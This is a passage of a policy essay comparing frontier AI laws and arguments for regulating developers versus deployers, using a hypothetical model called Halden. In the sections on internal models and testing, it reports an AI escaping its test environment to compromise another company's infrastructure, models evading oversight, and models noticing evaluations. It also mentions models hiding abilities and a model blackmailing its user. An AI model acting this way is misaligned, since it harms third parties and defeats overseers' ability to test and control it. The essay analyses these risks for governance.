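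Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a promise in the framework to withhold any model above a certain threshold has some legal force. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On the wording alone, it could weaken the promise and release Halden a week later.

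The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million. Legislators had cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amendments. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic information and report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

The American Enterprise Institute defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a virology score into a statute, but a less convincing one against giving an official the power to act on what a developer discloses, since that power need not include technical details that could go out of date.

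New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's approach. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements.

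The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have first filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a developer could meet both requirements without having tested its model.

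Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Large developers will need an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit should expose a company that claims to have run tests it never ran. It would not stop a company that ran every test,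 found a dangerous ability and followed a permissive framework, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied, not whether Halden is safe.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Above 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or designation by the Commission | Above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
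| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish test summaries | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus an annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
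| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop the release of a dangerous model | Yes, after an evaluation | No | No | No |

All three states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

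### Bills that would stop a release

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to write safety protocols before they began training a model, be able to shut the model down, and submit their safeguards to outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

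Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. A legislature could answer the first objection by choosing a better criterion for which models the law covers. The second applies to capability limits in general, because they are meant to work before anyone knows the setting in which a model will be used.

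New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of RAISE, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons or through crimes a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could ask a court for an order against the developer.

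Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists this ban under "strict liability", which normally means liability without fault. That label seems too strong, because the word "unreasonable" would have let a developer argue that it had taken sensible precautions. The text gave no test score at which a risk became unreasonable, so Halden's developer could not have been sure it was complying, and the attorney general would have needed experts to persuade a judge that it was violating the ban. The final version of RAISE dropped the ban.

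*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, in September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the talks. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

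Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. This could reverse the position under the original RAISE Act. If Halden's developer had to produce the proof, the government would not need to find the danger itself.

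Stan reports that the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows why the choice matters in its critique of a different proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model under that plan, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute therefore concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with about five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

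A power to block a release would have the same weakness if it lapsed at a deadline. If it instead lasted until the testers finished, an understaffed agency could delay harmless models for months, so legislators have to choose which risk to accept.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic (2026), which would have to obey these rules, asked Congress for some of them in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. It proposed that frontier developers test for a fixed set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, publish the findings and answer to an agency with authority to act. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposed trigger was more than 10^25 FLOP, combined with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Under the proposal, the government could block or delay a release.

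Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" as the condition for blocking a model. In October, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that the company had given lawmakers a draft bill limiting government action to imminent catastrophic risks. If the report is accurate, the difference is important. Halden could pose a significant risk on the day of its release because it would help any novice who asked, but the risk might not be imminent until a particular person started asking. An agency that had to wait until then would be in much the same position as the police.

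In November, Anthropic's chief executive set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

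The newest element is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days. A waiting period gives testers time to examine the model while it may have no outside users, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that the model is dangerous.

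These proposals come from the head of one company, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that they had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Models that stay inside the company

A limit that applies only at release does not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own staff, and such a model can still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

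The three state laws cover internal use, but they require only paperwork. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. Because California's legislators removed a requirement to publish the assessments, the public may learn nothing about a powerful model until the company releases it.

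The states' definitions of a "critical safety incident" would probably exclude much of what happened at Hugging Face. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk counts once it has caused harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer fits none of these categories.

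This was partly deliberate. The California amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was injured. Under that wording, a developer would have a strong reason to report an escape like OpenAI's.

OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It is less certain whether EU law covers a model used only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, excludes internal processes from the model duties only if they are not essential to providing a product or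 service to others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might count as essential. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because it stays in-house.

### What tests can miss

Testing can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because testers may miss an ability that other prompts, better tools or more time would reveal. If Halden's testers ask one blunt question about a pathogen and get a poor answer, a patient user who breaks the problem into 30 smaller questions may do better. The EU's Code therefore calls for developers to test a model with the skill a realistic misuser would have, and to guard against a model that hides its abilities. The state laws let developers choose how to test.

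A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought someone was testing it. This makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards, though it does not prove that the model concealed any ability.

Tests can also overstate a model's danger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. That result is worrying, but growing a virus also takes materials, equipment and manual skill, which the test doesn't measure. A law that blocked the release of every high-scoring model would stop some that could not enable a novice to do much. Uplift trials measure the danger more directly,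 but they are expensive, and so slow that a developer may finish its next model before the trial ends.

Abilities can also increase after the tests. A model can "reason" by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps often produce better answers. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88% when OpenAI used about 170 times as much computation on the answers. The model's training was the same in both runs, so a trigger based on training compute could not detect the difference. Maldonado makes the same objection to such triggers, because much of the cost of newer reasoning models comes from answering queries.

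Tools have a similar effect. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, gave a model a web browser and a computer to operate. OpenAI had no definite proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it treated the product as highly capable in biology under its own safety framework and added safeguards. OpenAI added the tools itself, so it could test the model with them. In the Halden case, the integrator might connect the model to a database of scientific papers and software for designing DNA, and the developer might never find out.

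New York's original bill would have addressed this problem by requiring developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computation or combining it with other software. The final law leaves out this list. Like California and Illinois, New York instead requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of its model, and the developer's own framework defines that term. A developer does not have to produce a new report when a customer attaches new tools to an unchanged model.

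### The same ability in attack and defence

Even with a perfect test, the developer would still have to decide what to do about an ability that also has good uses. The search for a flaw in a hospital's software is the same whether the person searching wants to repair it or exploit it. Knowledge of how a virus infects cells is useful for vaccines as well as weapons. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. If the developer removed Halden's skill at finding software flaws, the hospital's security staff could no longer use it, while attackers might switch to another company's model.

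The states' definition of catastrophic risk addresses part of this problem. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs Halden step by step probably falls outside the definition. Help with a biological weapon counts even if a person is in charge throughout. But a risk does not count if it comes from information that people could find in substantially similar form somewhere other than another general-purpose model. Halden's developer could therefore ignore an answer that repeats a textbook, but it would have to consider whether Halden combines scattered facts into expert-level help that no textbook gives.

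Many dangerous abilities are also useful, so developers tend to restrict who can use them. Halden's developer might refuse detailed virology questions from ordinary accounts but answer them for laboratories that have proved who they are. This preserves most of the benefit but requires the developer to judge whether a customer is a genuine researcher and what they want the answers for.

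## The case for binding deployers and the case for binding developers

A developer that answers virology questions only for verified laboratories relies on knowing who is asking, rather than relying on the model to recognise dangerous requests. People who want the law to bind deployers think most AI safety problems also depend on who is asking, because nobody can tell whether an answer is harmful without knowing how someone will use it.

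### Harm depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this with the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or file. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information about a person to write a persuasive phishing email tailored to them. But ordinary emails also mention urgent deadlines and ask the reader to open attachments. The harmful part is the attachment, which is not part of the model's input. Halden's developer could be sure of preventing phishing only by stopping Halden from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail and blocks known malicious links.

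They reason the same way about disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a model that never lies to summarise real news stories, then add the misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-made sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model cannot detect whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to block all nudity, since the public loses little when a model refuses to draw nudes and would lose a great deal if it refused to write emails. This correction is more useful than the essay's title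 because it requires a lawmaker to ask how much lawful use a developer must give up to stop the harmful use. The answer differs from one capability to the next.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, responded to the essay by arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that a blanket statement excluding either is unhelpful.

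Pathogens are the hardest test of the argument from context. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the relevant information was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They added that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on practical laboratory questions, which made it harder to maintain that models offer only what a search engine does. The point about refusals has held up better, because honest biologists still ask many of the same questions a bioterrorist would.

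Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it. A model has to screen requests one at a time, while an analyst who reviews an account later can read hundreds together and may know of an attack that shows what they were for. In the Halden chain, the duty to monitor and report would fall on the cloud host, or on the developer where it runs its own service. So even if harm depends on context, it doesn't follow that the law should bind only the deployer. However, a review that starts from an attack is of little use if the attack has caused an epidemic.

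### What a toolmaker can foresee

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of Answer.AI, opposed California's SB 1047 in April 2024, arguing that a developer cannot guarantee how others will use its model any more than the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. He expected that if the law held toolmakers liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make general-purpose tools. He wanted legislators to regulate risky applications instead, such as those in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

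Courts have tended not to hold the makers of older tools liable for their misuse. Wang and colleagues point out that telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone, because liability usually covers only harms the defendant could foresee. Regulators sometimes take the same approach to AI. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, bans fake product reviews but does not pursue the companies whose models wrote them, according to *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its author doubts that a developer could train a model to tell a spammer from a customer who wants help with an honest review.

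However, Teichmann's point about chemical weapons shows that a developer that cannot foresee every use may still foresee a dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also describe the final version of SB 1047 as requiring only reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Howard's objection, which is decisive against a law that makes developers responsible for everything, is much weaker against one that covers only a few kinds of disaster. It still applies in part, because a company without lawyers would have little idea of what a court would count as "reasonable care".

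Legislators who write rules on the use of AI also have to foresee its uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can, since most are generalists with little time to study AI, and future models may make new kinds of activity possible. Jérémie Harris, who works on AI safety, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one by one was a losing game of "whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks (transcript on openparliament.ca).

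One alternative is to regulate conduct without mentioning AI. Ball proposed this in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, written in May 2024 on the day OpenAI demonstrated a model that could hold spoken conversations. During the demonstration, an OpenAI researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and asked the model to guess his emotions. Ball noted that the EU had just banned this use of AI in workplaces and schools, although people may lawfully guess one another's emotions by looking. He would rather rely on laws that already forbid fraud, theft and murder by any method, and update them where AI makes new crimes possible. Legislators would then not have to predict how people will use a technology that changes every few months.

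This works well for fraud but would leave the call centre's staff with little protection. A supervisor does nothing wrong by noticing that an employee looks unhappy, but no supervisor could score the voices of 400 employees all day and keep the results, as a company using emotion recognition can. People who object to the technology at work mostly object to the scale of the monitoring and the permanence of the records. A law that treats the company like the supervisor doesn't address either objection, so they need a rule that mentions the technology.

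### Ability is not guilt

Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, compares capability limits to locking people up for crimes they might commit. Everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes people only after they act, assigns liability for the harm and maintains institutions for oversight. Stoica wants the same for AI. He is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder and executive chairman of three companies in the industry, including the data and AI firm Databricks.

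His practical argument is better than the analogy. To certify a model in advance, testers would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool and every setting, including tools that do not yet exist. For example, the integrator connects Halden to DNA-design software a year after the model's release.

The analogy fails because imprisonment harms the prisoner, whereas a limit on Halden burdens its developer and users but takes away nobody's liberty. Societies also restrict dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them, for instance by licensing the purchase of explosives. Stoica himself mentions the baseline qualifications that drivers and doctors need. The scale also differs, since one skilled criminal can be in only one place, while thousands of people can use copies of Halden at the same time.

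Stoica would keep testing before release as a baseline and add continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly would get some legal protection. Much of this work would fall to developers, because they can change a model when problems appear, so his proposals are less favourable to developers than his headline implies.

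He also proposes that conduct illegal for a human should stay illegal when AI carries it out or enables it, and that regulation should go no further. Like Ball's approach, this would rule out the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work. It would also make mandatory tests hard to justify for a model that has not yet enabled anything illegal, though Stoica accepts such tests.

### Who bears the cost of compliance

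Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules on models protect big companies from competition. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would profit if they had fewer rules to follow. A large developer can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law, he writes, while a start-up already struggles to pay for computing power and skilled staff. If fewer companies can afford to build models, consumers will have fewer to choose from.

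Perault compares models to hammers, because the law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but doesn't prescribe how hammers are made. He adds that American law left the basic protocols of the internet alone and regulated what people did with them. He wants governments to fund enforcement, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. This is sensible whatever one thinks about regulating models, because a use ban protects people only if someone investigates violations. The hammer comparison is less convincing. Governments regulate how companies make cars and medicines because buyers cannot judge the danger and the injuries may be severe, and Halden resembles those products in both respects.

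The state laws on frontier models largely address Perault's complaint about start-ups, because their main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A start-up that builds a product on Halden isn't among these firms. Defenders of Perault's position can reply that thresholds become outdated. Critics of SB 1047 feared that cheaper computing would gradually bring ordinary companies under the law, and legislators amended the bill to exclude models that cost less than $100 million to train.

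Rules on use can cost small and medium-sized firms more than rules on models do. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that regulating by use or risk sounds friendlier to the market but often covers far more of the economy. Ball called this a misunderstanding at the time, saying Hammond had overlooked laws on conduct. A commenter beneath Ball's article, evidently Hammond, replied that Ball's own example of the EU's overly broad ban illustrated Hammond's point. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan made much the same argument about rules on use as Hammond had.

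Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is Texas House Bill 1709, which the state's legislators considered until March 2025 before turning to the narrower Act now in force. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that smaller choices leading to the final one also counted. A company might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a language model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business, which the bill's exemption should have protected, but a firm just over the size limit might still have needed an assessment. Legislators in at least a dozen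 states had proposed the same basic framework.

A rule's total cost depends partly on how many organizations it binds, as some invented figures illustrate. If eight developers each spend €5 million a year on testing, the total is €40 million. If 100,000 employers each spend €2,000 on an assessment, the total is €200 million, although no employer pays much. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that paperwork discourages experiments, an effect this total leaves out. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that economies gain from a general-purpose technology mainly when many people experiment with it.

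This is a good argument against requiring an assessment for every sensitive use, but a much weaker one against a narrow ban. An employer that doesn't want to read its staff's emotions can comply with the EU's ban by doing nothing. The cost of a rule on use therefore depends mostly on whether the legislature forbids a few practices or requires every user to document its use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not advocate rules on models either, preferring that frontier laws cover large AI companies rather than particular models or uses. But they think some risks cannot be dealt with at the point of use, and the case for binding developers starts from those risks.

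### Harms that nobody can undo

Britain tried regulating AI only at the point of use. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government said existing regulators should deal with the use of AI and leave the technology itself alone (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). ChatGPT's release that November strengthened doubts about whether this was enough. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks but did not regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap but had not done so by July 2025. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. Britain's experience shows a government that clearly preferred rules on use coming to doubt that they were sufficient, though it doesn't prove that such rules fail, since no disaster followed.

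Wang and colleagues generally oppose regulating models, but they make an exception for harms that no court can reverse. They accept rules on the technology when the aim is to make something impossible, not merely illegal. They compare this to nuclear safety, where governments control access to materials and prescribe how plants operate because nobody can undo a meltdown. They set three conditions: a rule on use must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule on the technology must exceed the harm it does.

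A legislature would fail the first condition for the call centre, since the EU has already written a workable ban. It would probably meet the first condition for the pathogen, but the second is open to dispute. Catastrophes have little or no history from which to calculate a probability, and the physical obstacles to making a weapon remain. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the whole "risk chain" from a bad intention to the release of a pathogen. Governments can license researchers who handle dangerous agents, enforce security in laboratories and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, all without binding AI developers or deployers.

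The physical obstacles are a reason to accept a milder limit on Halden but a poor reason to have none, because each barrier might fail and it makes sense to have more than one. Wang and colleagues note that AI might find ways to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody controls, which would bypass some of the later barriers.

Wang and colleagues also warn that companies can obey a technical rule while defeating its purpose. The EU regulated crops altered with one method of genetic engineering, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be no safer. An AI developer could similarly keep its training just below a compute threshold and have the model use more computation for each answer.

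### Culprits whom no penalty deters

A fine or a lawsuit changes behaviour only if the person who might have to pay cares about paying. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, studied when society should make people pay for the harm they cause and when it should tell them beforehand which precautions to take. He identified four factors:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
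- whether the parties could pay in full for the harm
- whether they might escape a lawsuit
- how much each method costs to administer

Shavell compared liability, under which the injurer pays after the harm, with rules that apply before it. His analysis carries over fairly well to the choice between binding deployers and binding developers. A use ban enforced with fines after the act shares two weaknesses of liability, since the offender may be too poor to pay or may never be caught. A capability limit is a precaution that the law requires in advance, so it shares a weakness of such rules, which is that regulators may know too little to set them well.

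Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the problem in two formulas. Society wants a company to choose the spending on precautions, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

x + p(x) × h

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and h is the harm if one happens. But a company that only has to fear a lawsuit minimises a different total:

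x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

A firm has assets worth y and faces a probability q of being sued. It cannot pay more than it owns, so it considers only the smaller of the harm and its assets.

A hypothetical start-up has a model with a 10% chance of causing €1 billion of harm. Each €7 million it spends on safeguards halves that chance. The first €7 million reduces the expected harm by €50 million, the second by €25 million and the third by €12.5 million. A fourth would reduce it by only €6.25 million, less than it costs, so the best outcome for society is for the start-up to spend €21 million and bring the risk down to 1.25%. But the start-up owns only €400 million and has a 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit, so an accident would cost it €200 million on average. The first €7 million of safeguards therefore saves it €10 million, and the second would save it only €5 million. If it spends only what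 benefits itself, it stops after the first €7 million and leaves the risk at 5%, four times the level that is best for society.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan give the usual names for the two causes in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. An injurer who cannot pay the damages is "judgment proof", and one nobody brings to court is a "disappearing defendant". The person with the laboratory questions could be both.

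The call centre case is different, as another set of invented figures shows. Suppose the employer would gain €200,000 from reading its staff's emotions and faces a 10% chance of a €5 million fine. The expected fine is €500,000, so the ban deters an employer that cares about money. If the chance of a fine fell below 4%, the expected fine would be less than the €200,000 gain and the ban would stop deterring the employer. This is a concern because the first year of the EU's bans passed without any announced enforcement, but a legislature can respond with more inspectors or larger fines.

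Suppose an attacker owns €50,000 and has a 50% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is €25,000, but the attack would cause €10 billion in harm. A larger fine would not raise the expected penalty, because the attacker has no more money to lose, and certain detection would raise it only to €50,000. The law would have to prevent the attack some other way.

A capability limit might do that, but lawful users pay for it. If restrictions on Halden cost biologists and other honest users €100 million a year, they are worth it only if they cut the yearly chance of the €10 billion harm by more than one percentage point, since 1% of €10 billion is €100 million. If the chance was only 0.5% without them, even a perfect limit would cost more than it saved. Identity checks that cost honest users €5 million a year would be worth it if they cut the chance by more than 0.05 percentage points.

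These calculations leave out a lot. The employer's calculation omits its reputation and the harm to its staff, so it shows whether the ban deters but not whether the ban is a good idea. The attacker's calculation omits prison, which scares some people who have no money to lose. It also assumes the attacker weighs costs, which someone who wants to kill may not do. The €10 billion includes a monetary value for deaths, and many people would pay far more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. The €100 million may understate honest users' losses if a refused question delays a vaccine. If the same safeguards prevent several kinds of harm, the calculation should count all of them.

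The largest unknown is the probability. Nobody can measure a yearly chance of 1% for an event that has never happened, let alone how much a filter reduces it. The calculation should also count only the extra risk that Halden adds, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "marginal risk". That risk is small if the attacker could get equally good help from another model. The sums are still useful because they show which facts people disagree about. Two people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions about the same limit if one thinks the yearly chance is one in 10,000 and the other thinks it is one in 20.

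Shavell's four factors point in different directions for the two Halden cases.

| Factor | Call centre | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the risk | The employer knows its purpose; an authority learns of it from complaints or inspections | The developer knows the ability; only the user knows the plan |
| Can the culprit pay? | Usually | No |
| Might the culprit escape? | Yes, but a higher fine can make up for it | Yes, and a higher fine does not help |
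| Cost of administration | Authorities investigate only suspected breaches | Developers test every model the law covers, including harmless ones |

Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because the authority cannot see how much risk each company creates and so sets one standard for all of them. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is usually best. The authority can then set a lower standard than it would with regulation alone, because riskier companies will exceed it for fear of being sued. If lawsuits have almost no effect, as with the attacker, the authority has to rely on regulation.

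### Who has the information and the means

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, argued in 1970 that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions against them and running the legal system (see the survey by Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). This suggests placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost.

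Calabresi and Hirschoff turned the idea into a legal test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under the older test, named after the judge Learned Hand, a court has to work out whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, and finds the defendant negligent if so. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court decides only who was in the best position to compare those costs and act on the result. That party then pays for the accidents and decides which precautions are worthwhile.

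In the call centre, the employer is the cheapest cost avoider. It can prevent the harm by not asking Halden about resentment, and it would lose only information it should not have. The developer could prevent the same harm only by making Halden worse at detecting tone of voice for everybody.

In the pathogen case, the attacker could also prevent the harm at no cost, by not attacking. But Calabresi and Hirschoff's test requires someone who will act on the comparison, and the attacker will not. Lawmakers then have to look for the party that can prevent the harm at the next lowest cost, which is probably the developer, because it has already tested Halden and can make one change in the model that reaches every product built on it.

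Developers have an even clearer advantage when the danger comes from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an AI system that blackmails or defrauds its own user. The tendency would have arisen during training, and the user could not detect or correct it, so a rule requiring users to be careful would put the duty on the victim.

Developers may prefer not to learn what their models can do, though. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies willingly look for faults they can fix, such as offensive answers. Companies have less reason to find out whether a model could help with hacking if they can't prevent it, because they would then have to admit that they released the model knowing this. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same problem in any law that applies only once someone discovers a dangerous ability, since a company could avoid the law by not looking.

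A legislature can reduce the problem by requiring the same tests of every large developer, whatever the results, and by having outsiders do some of the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour outside testers but warn that these testers have their own interests. They wrote in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks especially seriously.

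### Few developers, many users

The law quite often makes one party responsible for preventing another's wrongdoing. Some people think it unfair to do this to developers, since even a well-informed developer is not the person who commits the crime. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) studies liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can make fraud much harder by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman describes such people as helping to enforce the law, alongside penalties for the main wrongdoer.

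Halden's developer could be a gatekeeper in this sense, because it can refuse an answer, close an account or keep the model off the market. This is practical because there are few developers. An authority can read the test results of five or ten companies and visit their offices. Supervising millions of account holders as closely would mean watching nearly everyone, which would intrude far more than any duty on a developer. Wang and colleagues, despite their doubts about rules on models, agree that the largest developers should not escape responsibility for what happens downstream. These developers are few, have great market power, and keep control over the core of the systems they release.

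Gatekeepers tend to be too strict if the law punishes them for the wrongdoers they let through but not for the honest people they turn away. If Halden's developer faced ruin over one missed poisoner and no penalty for refusing 10,000 biologists, it would refuse the biologists. A law can partly correct this by protecting a developer that followed a sound procedure, even if a wrongdoer got past it. The biologists can also complain or switch to a competitor, which gives the developer a commercial reason not to refuse too many of them.

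The freedom to go elsewhere is also the main weakness of gatekeeping. An accountant's refusal stops a fraud only if the client cannot find another who will help. Someone whom Halden's developer turns away can try a less careful company, perhaps in a country without such a law, or download an open-weight model that has no gatekeeper. A limit on five or ten companies therefore protects the public only while nobody else offers the same capability.

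## How open weights affect each kind of rule

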